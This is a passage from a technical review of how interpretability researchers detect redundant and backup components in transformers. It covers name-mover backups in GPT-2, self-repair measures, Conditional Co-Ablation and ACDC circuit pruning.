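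They applied the method to GPT-2 small on three tasks: choosing the right name, completing a year with a later one, and matching a pronoun to its noun. As a check on the name task, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver and measured the KL divergence. For AND gates, removing two connections raised the divergence about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one raised it only a little, and for ADDER gates, removing two raised it much more than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the method itself, which gives that label to connections whose removal seemed not to matter.

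The proportions of the gates depended on the search method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. A gradient-based method found far fewer OR connections than the other kinds, and a method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections and few of the other two kinds. We therefore can't infer from these figures how common OR gates are in GPT-2. The balance between AND and OR also arises partly because Chen and colleagues kept the removal circuit and the restoration circuit at about the same size, and two sets of equal size always have the same number of members outside their overlap. If one circuit is much larger than the other, the method mislabels some ADDER connections as AND or OR.

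The evidence that OR gates join backup paths comes from the functions of their senders. In the circuit that the greedy search found for the name task, the senders of an OR gate almost always had the same function, according to the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. For example, several induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head. AND gates usually combined different functions, such as detecting a repeated token and recording the previous token, both of which an induction head needs. However, a shared function is only indirect evidence that one path can replace another.

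### Every subset of twelve neurons

If a group is small enough, a researcher can test every combination of its components. Yavuz did this for groups of 12 MLP neurons, each with 4,096 subsets, in a second study on two-step questions. One question is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step, which Yavuz calls the bridge, is Simba.

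For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their values at the last token with the values they take when the model is given only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The margin is the logit of the right answer (here, Scar) minus that of the bridge (Simba). Yavuz used only questions that the model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1. A subset of the neurons is sufficient if patching it makes the margin negative. A sufficient subset is minimal if it contains no smaller one.

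| Model | Questions | Changed by all 12 neurons | Size of smallest sufficient subset: median (range) | Questions with disjoint sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer. Of the questions whose answer changed when the full group was patched, the last column counts those for which two subsets with no neurons in common were each sufficient.

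"Sufficient" here means that patching a subset is enough to change the answer, not that the subset alone can sustain it. If patching either of two disjoint subsets changes the answer from Scar to Simba, the model needs both subsets intact to prefer Scar. The two subsets therefore have an AND relation with respect to the right answer, and neither is redundant. Part of the intervention is redundant, however, because the experimenter could have changed the answer without patching most of the 12 neurons.

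Disjoint subsets also don't require any special relation between the neurons. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6 and the effects add. If the clean margin is 2, any four neurons are enough to bring it to zero or below, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the clean margin is 4, seven neurons are needed, so the group can't contain two separate sets. Yavuz observed this kind of dependence on the margin, finding disjoint subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a clean margin below 4 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, and the questions with large margins may differ in other ways.

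The measured effects were close to additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. The scaling factors were about 0.8, so subsets did somewhat less damage than the sum of their members, whereas backups would make them do more. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons showed an interaction above the detection threshold, but that threshold was high because low-precision arithmetic introduced errors of up to 0.5 logits and Yavuz required an interaction of at least three times the error.

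The way Yavuz selected the neurons also favours additivity. All 12 were chosen for their individual effects, measured or estimated, so the group would tend to exclude neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also did not confirm the disjoint subsets by letting the model write its answer. The four subsets of Qwen3-1.7B neurons that Yavuz did check this way, on the Lion King question, all shared two neurons. Part of the effect is general disruption, because patching in values from an unrelated two-step question removed 85% to 92% of the margin in the median case.

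### Three components and more

Pairwise interactions can all be zero while a larger group is indispensable. If any one of three components is enough to keep the output at 1, removing one or two of them does nothing, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction is 0. Removing all three costs 1. The three-way interaction,

I(A, B, C) = D({A, B, C}) − D({A, B}) − D({A, C}) − D({B, C}) + D({A}) + D({B}) + D({C}),

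is 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint damage from any set equals the sum of the single effects plus the interactions of all its subsets with two or more members. For 12 components, there are 4,083 such interactions.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, make a related point with a network that computes whether an odd number of its three inputs are 1. When random values replace the missing inputs, knowing one or two inputs doesn't help predict the output, but all three together determine it. Some standard pairwise scores are then zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +¼ or −¼, which looks like a relation between two inputs where none exists.

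Aghilar and colleagues instead record each component's gain, which is how much it reduces the loss, when it is added to every possible set of the others. Redundancy is the component's gain when added alone minus its lowest gain in any set. Synergy is its highest gain in any set minus its gain alone. With 1 − Y as the loss, A in the OR network has a gain of 1 alone and 0 when B is present, so its redundancy is 1 and its synergy is 0. In the AND network, its gain is 0 alone and 1 when B is present, so its redundancy is 0 and its synergy is 1. This method measures redundancy and synergy separately, whereas a single signed number can combine them. However, it again requires every subset, and Aghilar and colleagues computed it in full for only ten heads of GPT-2.

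Evidence on three-way removals comes from biology. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. The components were features, directions in the residual stream that a separate network had learned to pick out. Kendiukhov formed eight triplets, each with one feature from layers 0, 5 and 11 and related biological labels, and removed them singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells. The effect on each feature in layer 17 was Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, and the summary was the ratio

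R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

The ratio averaged about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in only 7. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed.

By the sign rule for damage, these results suggest that the features are not backups for one another. Removing the third feature after the other two usually had almost no further effect. If the three features could stand in for one another, removing the last would do the most damage and the ratio would exceed 1. For a perfect AND relation, the ratio would be 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets. Since each triplet spans three depths, an early feature may act partly through a later one, so removing either interrupts the same path.

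The measure could also produce low ratios without any interaction. Because the ratio uses absolute values, two additive effects of +1 and −1 give a ratio of 0. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts can also lower the ratio. Suppose each removal shifts a target by the same average amount, and the shifts vary independently from cell to cell. Two removals then double the average but multiply the standard deviation by √2, which gives a ratio of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. For three removals, the ratio is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Both values are close to what Kendiukhov found, so a test for interaction would need the signed, unstandardized changes.

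## Backups: components that matter only after others are removed

The best-studied backups are attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the output. On the Mary-and-John prompt, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do most of this copying (9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). Wang and colleagues found them by patching the direct path from each head to the logits and called them name movers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the right name, and they copy whichever name they attend to. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are called negative name movers because they attend in the same way but lower the logits of the names they attend to.

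Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that now wrote the right name to the output. The eight strongest became known as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two favoured the wrong name.

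### What a single removal finds

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal in 2026 with zeros instead of means. They also measured what each group of heads wrote directly towards the logit difference:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

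(MLPs and the token embedding supply the remainder.) The name movers contributed almost as much as the entire logit difference, but removing them reduced that difference by only 0.28. The eight backups offset 1.11 of the loss, about half of the total compensation. The other heads offset slightly more, 1.17, because their combined contribution switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

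On average, removing one name mover lowered the logit difference by 0.10 (4%), and removing one backup lowered it by 0.05 (2%). With a tolerance of 5%, the average head in either group would count as redundant.

Calling a name mover redundant correctly describes the effect of deleting it alone, but is misleading about how the intact model gets its answer, since each name mover contributes about 0.84 to the logit difference on average. The label is roughly correct for backups in the intact model, but they matter more after the name movers are removed. Removing all eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 while the name movers are in place and by 1.02 once they are gone. Deleting all eleven heads because each passed the test alone would lower it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their single effects, 0.67.

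### Measuring compensation

McGrath and colleagues named this kind of response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Their measure adds up the changes in the direct effects of all later components. Let c_k be what component k writes directly towards the logit of the predicted token in the clean run, and c̃_k what it writes after the ablation of an earlier component j. The compensatory effect is

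CE_j = Σ_{k after j} (c̃_k − c_k).

If the normalization scale stays constant and the replacement for component j contributes nothing, replacing j changes the logit by −c_j + CE_j, where c_j is j's direct contribution and CE_j is the compensatory effect. In the earlier example with a stand-in, head A contributes 2.0 and head B's contribution rises from 0 to 1.7 when A is missing, so the compensatory effect is 1.7 and the logit changes by −0.3.

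In examples from a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while most of the others hardly changed. Later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Direct and compensatory effects were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

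The compensatory effect can be the same whether a component starts promoting the answer or stops suppressing it. In the erasure variant of the example, B writes −1.7 in the clean run and 0 after A is removed, so the compensatory effect is again 1.7.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They define

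self-repair = Δlogit − Δc,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and Δc is the change in what the ablated head itself writes. If a head writes 0.5 towards the correct token and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

When many of the heads in the later layers of several model families were removed, later components compensated on the tokens where those heads mattered most. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. A small average effect from removing a head may therefore combine tokens with almost no repair and tokens with too much.

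### Normalization and opposing neurons

Part of self-repair involves no other component at all, because an ablation can also change the final normalization scale, as an earlier example showed. If the scale goes from S to S′ and no heads or MLPs follow the ablated head, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δc.

If the head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and removing it shrinks the scale by 2% (S/S′ ≈ 1.02), the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

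The normalization scale tends to shrink because components often write in similar directions, so removing one reduces the norm of the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this estimate rough because they had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100%. If removing a head does little harm for this reason, the head is not substitutable, because no other component supplies what it supplied.

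Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. They found that it often came from neurons that normally erase part of what the head writes and erase less once the head is removed, an effect they call anti-erasure.

A few neurons often accounted for much of this response. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the strongest compensating neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Picking the largest of thousands of changes exaggerates how concentrated the response is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final MLP undergo small changes that mostly cancel.

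### Why a model would have backups

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, cannot be the general explanation for backups, because McGrath and colleagues found them in a Google DeepMind model trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, which rewards tolerance to damage.

Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines a draft answer in the residual stream. Several heads can copy a name, and the earliest one to detect that a name is needed copies it and signals that the task is done. If a researcher removes that head, the residual stream still indicates that a name is needed, so a later head copies it.

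When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to copy names. They also copied names in some ordinary text, with nothing removed. They are therefore backups on the Mary-and-John task, but not on all text. Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups, though Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

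### Conditional Co-Ablation

The experiments so far measure how components respond to an ablation. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues published Conditional Co-Ablation, a method that searches for backups to a set S of primary components supplied by the researcher. For every other component u, it measures how much the effect of removing u grows when S has already been removed.

Let z_M be the model's logits after zeroing a set of components M, and z_∅ the clean logits. The effect of removing u is

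δ_u = z_∅ − z_{u} in the intact model, and

δ_{u|S} = z_S − z_{S∪{u}} without S.

The score is the difference in size between the two effects:

score(u) = size(δ_{u|S}) − size(δ_u).

The size of a change v in the logits is its variance under the clean distribution p, averaged over prompts:

size(v) = E_x[ Σ_t p(t) (v_t − v̄)² ], where v̄ = Σ_t p(t) v_t.

An equal shift in all logits has size 0, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For small changes, the size is about twice the KL divergence.

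When only two tokens are possible, the size is p(1 − p)d², where d is the change in the logit difference. In the example with a stand-in, the clean logit difference is 3.0, so p(Mary) is 0.953 and p(1 − p) is 0.045. Removing B changes nothing while A is present but lowers the logit difference by 1.7 after A is removed, so B's score is 0.045 × 1.7² = 0.13. A head with an effect of 1.0 in both conditions scores 0, however important it is. In the erasure variant, B's effect shrinks from 1.7 to 0, so its score is −0.49. The score therefore distinguishes a component that takes over from one that stops opposing, which the compensatory effect does not.

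### Why the intact network may not reveal a backup

The background section mentioned a proof by Gong and colleagues that a backup and an irrelevant component can look the same in the intact network. Their construction has a primary path with strength q, a backup with activation b and an irrelevant component with activation n. The logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) b] w,

where w is the direction that favours the answer. In the intact network, q = b = n = 1. The factor (1 − q) is then zero, so b has no influence on the logits. Neither does n, which does not appear in the formula. The two components have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same effect when removed (none).

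Removing the primary path sets q to 0, so the bracket becomes b. The logits stay the same because b is 1, but removing the backup as well takes away w. Removing n still has no effect. Conditional Co-Ablation therefore gives the backup a positive score and n a score of zero.

The proof covers only measurements made on one component at a time in the intact network, and only backups that are completely dormant. Other measurements on the intact network can identify backups. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the last token to the correct name picks out the backups very well, but this requires knowing what a name mover does.

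A second proof connects the score to the interactions described in the previous section. Write I_T for the interaction among a set of components T, the part of their joint effect that no smaller subset explains. Then

δ_{u|S} − δ_u = Σ I_{R∪{u}}, summed over all non-empty subsets R of S.

For three name movers, the sum has seven interaction terms: three for pairs, three for triples and one for all four components. Conditional Co-Ablation measures the total without computing each term separately. It needed 283 runs over the prompts for the 141 candidate heads, while computing just the pairs would take 567. Terms can cancel in the total, so a score of zero does not prove that every interaction is zero.

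### Tests on the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could find the eight backups among the 141 heads left after excluding the name movers. They scored each ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

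| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| growth of the effect (Conditional Co-Ablation) | 0.941 |

Pairing each of the 8 backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs. A score of 0.941 means that about 1,001 pairs are in the right order, compared with about 708 at 0.665. The score can be this high even though only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, because a few errors near the top affect only a small share of the pairs.

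The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second list of five dormant heads using only the intact model. Conditional Co-Ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and single removal scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

The high score depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the model is disturbed. Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would make the same backups appear. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.40.

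The shrinking normalization scale does not explain the result either. Holding the scales at their clean values raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983 and left about 81% of the backups' growth intact.

To test whether the backups' response matters for the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs in the intact model, so they could not react. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that Conditional Co-Ablation ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. Freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient-based estimate lowered it by 1.36, although none of them is a known backup. The test shows that a group's response supports the answer, but a larger drop does not make the group more likely to be the backups.

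The evidence outside this task is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared, for four types of primary head, each head's score with the loss caused by freezing it. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed induction heads together with ten more heads. Removing the ten chosen by Conditional Co-Ablation always did more damage than removing random ones, but on average no more than removing those chosen by the gradient-based estimate. Someone must also supply the primary set, so the method cannot discover a primary and its backup together.

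### Switches and fixed responses

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that later components respond to the earlier signal all the time, with a fixed strength, and that many of them oppose it. In their account, ablation removes this opposition, whereas the word "backup" suggests that it switches on an idle component.

In the three simple functions below, x is the signal from an earlier component and u is its normal value. McGrath and colleagues use the first two to illustrate erasure and self-repair, and the third has the form of Gong and colleagues' construction.

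| What the later component adds | x = u (intact) | x = u/2 | x = 0 (removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser: −x | −u | −u/2 | 0 |
| Switch: 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 0 | u | u |
| Proportional backup: u − x | 0 | u/2 | u |

Completely removing the signal raises the later component's contribution by u in every row, so only an intermediate value of x can distinguish the switch from the other two.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They gave four language models statements to judge true or false, each paired with a version that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. They set the neuron to

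a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ (a − a′)/2.

The dose λ is 1 in the clean run, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements and −1 when the neuron has its partner's value.

Any ablation with a value v corresponds to the dose λ = (2v − a − a′)/(a − a′), so the same ablation can have opposite effects on two prompts. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zeroing it gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false statement, which strengthens it.

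At each dose, they measured how much a later direction r contributes to the verdict. (A direction here is a neuron or a similar small unit with a fixed output vector.) They replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, computed at the partner's own dose λ, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. Their proposed law is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the contribution at the midpoint and γ_r is a fixed slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

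One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the margin on true statements by 2.86 in the clean run, but by only 0.50 when the core was set to its partner's value. The fitted line gives reductions of 2.94 and 0.62. A researcher who saw only the ablated run might describe this neuron as compensating for the core, although it still pushed the model away from the right verdict.

### How well the straight line holds

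Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

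The count shows that 68 directions respond to the core, but not that they respond linearly, since an abrupt switch would also give a non-zero slope. The held-out doses are better evidence about the shape of the response, although they lie between doses used in the fit. A gentle curve predicted them more accurately than the line did. The results therefore favour a gradual response over an abrupt one but do not establish that it is exactly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law fails.

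Averaging could also make the response look smoother than it is. If a component switches on abruptly but at a different dose for each prompt, its mean response over hundreds of prompts can still change gradually.

On the Mary-and-John task, Ahmad and colleagues varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten later heads. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.886, for the negative name mover 10.7, while the steepest among the backups was −0.127. Two backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response, and the other negative name mover responded along a curve. With a different choice of reference values, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the fitted lines predicted responses at held-out doses less well.

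Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup is head 10.6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed the name movers. The disagreement may arise because zeroing a head is a different intervention from replacing its activation with one from another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are truly inactive until others are ablated.

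Gong and colleagues' own data nevertheless support a gradual response. They scaled the name movers down in steps and measured the average cost of then removing one backup:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The performance loss grows by almost the same amount at every step. This fits the proportional backup in the earlier table better than it fits the switch, though the same caution about averages applies.

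### Opposition released or work taken over

A negative slope does not show that a component opposes the answer in the intact model. The eraser and the proportional backup both have a slope of −1 and differ only in the constant term. Ahmad and colleagues call both kinds counterweights, but the two have different implications for redundancy.

The pairwise interaction does not separate them either. The table gives the damage from each removal in the two versions of the earlier example, with a negative number where removal helps:

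| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes over from A | 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.7 |
| B opposes A | 0.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 | +1.7 |

If B takes over A's work when A is removed, A is largely substitutable, and deleting it is safe only as long as B remains. If B opposes A, no other component can do A's work, but both can be removed with little effect. Removing B alone, and then removing both, distinguishes the two cases.

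In GPT-2 small, the eight backup heads take over part of the work when the name movers are removed. They push the output towards the right name even in the intact model, and removing them together with the name movers does far more damage than removing either group alone. The other heads go from pushing the output away from the right name to pushing it slightly towards that name, so much of their contribution to the recovery comes from losing their negative effect.

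Whether a backup responds gradually also affects whether it is safe to delete. A true switch would do nothing in an undamaged model, so deleting it would have no effect until another component failed. A gradual backup contributes whenever the primary's signal is weak, and the signal's range on natural inputs includes the doses between −1 and 1. Deleting it could therefore harm an undamaged model on inputs where the signal is weak, while a test that averages over prompts with a strong signal would find almost no effect.

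Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect but perfect self-repair is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for". Under the definitions used here, it cannot be irrelevant if another component takes over, because removing both would change the output. The repair may instead come from a component that stops opposing the removed one, or from a smaller normalization scale. In those cases, removing a second component may not reveal a substitute, and the first component's importance shows only when the researcher freezes the network's response to its removal.

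## How circuit analysis combines the two kinds of criteria

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose to explain one behaviour. They treat everything outside the circuit as redundant for that behaviour. Some of it may be irrelevant, but some may be able to take over when the circuit fails, and a good analysis has to distinguish the two.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

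Wang and colleagues set three conditions for their circuit in GPT-2 small. M is the set of all components, S is the proposed circuit, and F(S) is the average output measure, such as the logit difference, when every component outside S is given a replacement value. The symbol ∖ means "without".

- S is faithful if |F(M) − F(S)| is small. The circuit alone then performs about as well as the model.
- S is complete if |F(M∖K) − F(S∖K)| is small for every subset K of S. Damaging the circuit and the model in the same way then has about the same result.
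- S is minimal if, for every component v in S, there is a subset K of S∖{v} for which |F(S∖K) − F(S∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large. Every member then matters in at least one damaged version of the circuit.

Faithfulness, minimality and completeness all compare outputs, so they are downstream-level criteria. In the toy network Y = min(1, A + B), with X = 1 and zero as the replacement value, the circuit {A} is faithful because it outputs 1, like the whole network. It is minimal because removing A changes its output to 0. But it is incomplete because, when K = {A} is removed from both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1 through B.

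| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | yes | no | yes |
| {B} | yes | no | yes |
| {A, B} | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, C} | yes | no | no |
| {A, B, C} | yes | yes | no |

Only {A, B} meets all three conditions. It counts as minimal even though removing A alone changes nothing, because A matters once B is also removed. This definition of minimality excludes the irrelevant C but keeps components that can replace each other.

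*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures minimality as the share of the network's connections that the circuit keeps. By that measure, {A} and {B} are each better than {A, B}, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit tends to leave out one of the two substitutes.

Completeness is the condition that detects a missing backup. A circuit for GPT-2 small that included the name movers but not the backup name movers would fail it, because removing the name movers would damage the circuit far more than the full model. Completeness is also the hardest condition to check, because it must hold for every subset of the circuit's heads, and Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets.

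Setting K = S removes the whole circuit from the model. If the model still performs well, something outside the circuit can do the same work. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this test on 75 circuits, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. But the test can miss a backup that depends on part of the circuit. If B takes over from A but needs the output of an earlier member E, removing the whole circuit also disables B, so B can be detected only by a removal that keeps E.

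### Pruning by a threshold

Researchers first found circuits by hand. In 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. It works on edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component.

ACDC starts with H, the set of all edges, and moves from the output back towards the input. At each edge e, it replaces the value the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge for good if

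D_KL(M ‖ H∖{e}) − D_KL(M ‖ H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold and D_KL compares the output distribution of the full model with that of the pruned one. Deleted edges go on carrying their corrupted values while ACDC tests the rest.

ACDC therefore does not delete A, B and C together from the toy network just because each has no effect alone. Like any greedy search, it keeps whichever of A and B it tests last.

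The final circuit does not show why a component was left out. If ACDC tests A first, it deletes A because B is still in place and deletes C because nothing reads its output, leaving the circuit {B}. Distinguishing the two reasons takes a second experiment, such as removing B from the original network and testing A and C again.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, varied the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer of GPT-2 small, keeping the threshold fixed. On the name task, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit. With zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, the average rose to 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every circuit. The numbering of heads within a layer does not affect the model's computation, so these differences come from the search.

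Small effects also accumulate, so edges that are nearly irrelevant individually can matter as a group. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied ACDC to Pythia-410m, whose graph has 80,581 edges, with a threshold of about 0.00025. One of the resulting circuits kept 4.3% of the edges. Each of the roughly 77,000 deletions raised the KL divergence by less than the threshold, given the earlier deletions, but together they produced a divergence of 0.29, more than 1,000 times the threshold.

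Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges selected in most runs. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But the rule could discard components that substitute for one another. If any one of three components is enough and each run keeps one at random, each appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote over many runs would discard all three.

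### Similar heads in a jet classifier

ACDC uses only the output. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses both kinds of criteria on a small transformer that classifies whether a jet, a spray of particles produced in a collider, came from a top quark. The study selected six of the model's 16 main attention heads by how much damage zeroing each one did.

For the representation-level test, the study averaged each head's output over 3,000 jets and computed the cosine similarity between these averages. The two heads from layer 0 formed one cluster and the three from layer 1 formed another. For the downstream-level test, the study removed the heads one at a time and in pairs, then calculated each pair's interaction. The table shows all four same-layer pairs and one pair from different layers (L0H1 is head 1 of layer 0). The damage from removing each head alone is derived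 from the sums that the study reports.

| Pair | Cosine | Damage from each alone | Joint damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | 0.92 | 1.51, 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| L1H3, L1H0 | 0.95 | 1.50, 0.74 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| L1H3, L1H1 | 0.90 | 1.50, 0.64 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.81 | 0.74, 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| L1H3, L0H2 | 0.11 | 1.50, 0.73 | 2.25 | +0.02 |

The three pairs of heads with cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.95 have the most negative interactions, which the study calls the strongest redundancy. It concludes that the two levels agree, because a head partly compensates when another with a similar representation is missing.

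Some agreement is likely within a layer, because later layers receive only the sum of its heads' outputs. If two heads wrote parallel vectors in a fixed proportion on every jet, either head could be rescaled to replace the other without changing that sum. This isn't guaranteed for heads in different layers, because the components between them read the earlier head's output but not the later one's.

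The pairwise experiment, however, appears to contain an error. In all four pairs within a layer, the joint damage equals the damage from removing one of the two heads alone, up to rounding. None of the 11 pairs from different layers shows this pattern. This would happen if masking a second head in a layer accidentally switched the first one back on. The interaction would then equal minus the damage from removing the head that was switched back on, and the top three pairs would stand out only because each contains L0H1 or L1H3, the two most important heads. In that case, the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of removing similar heads together.

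Other results in the study suggest that the similar heads are not interchangeable. The study built the circuit one head at a time, masking all the others, and measured the ROC-AUC for separating top-quark jets from background jets. Adding L1H3 raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, the largest gain after the first head, even though the circuit already contained L1H0, the head most similar to L1H3. When the study patched single heads from clean runs into corrupted ones, L0H1 and L0H2 moved the output in opposite directions.

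This mismatch may arise because the cosine measure compares the heads' average outputs, which don't show how each head's output varies from jet to jet. Two heads with parallel averages can still respond to entirely different features of a jet.

A disagreement between the levels would also have been informative. If the heads had high similarity but an interaction near zero, they would be writing much the same thing, but the model would be using both contributions, as in Y = (A + B)/2. If they had low similarity but a large positive interaction, different signals could serve the same purpose, and a search based on similarity would miss this kind of backup.

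### A combined procedure

Researchers can order these tests so that each covers a weakness of the one before. The following sequence combines the methods described so far and is not a published protocol.

1. Replace the component alone, once with zero and once with a mean or resampled value, and let the rest of the network respond. An effect under zero only means that the model relies on a constant signal.
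2. Compare the component's activations with those of the others, using correlation or R², and list the closest matches. Similarity predicts output changes too poorly to settle anything, so this step only proposes candidates.
3. Remove the component together with each candidate and compare the joint damage with the sum of the single damages.
4. Start from a removal that does damage, put one component back, rescaled if necessary, and measure how much of the damage it repairs.
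5. Take the proposed circuit, remove different parts of it, and measure each time what removing the component adds.

The toy network with X = 1 gives these results. The mean is over the inputs 0 and 1, and the proposed circuit is {A, B}.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y with the component at 0, and at its mean of 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Perfectly correlated with | B, C | A, C | A, B |
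| Y after joint removal with each of these | 0 with B, 1 with C | 0 with A, 1 with C | 1 with A, 1 with B |
| Y when all three are removed and only this one is put back | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest change in Y when it is removed after part of the circuit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

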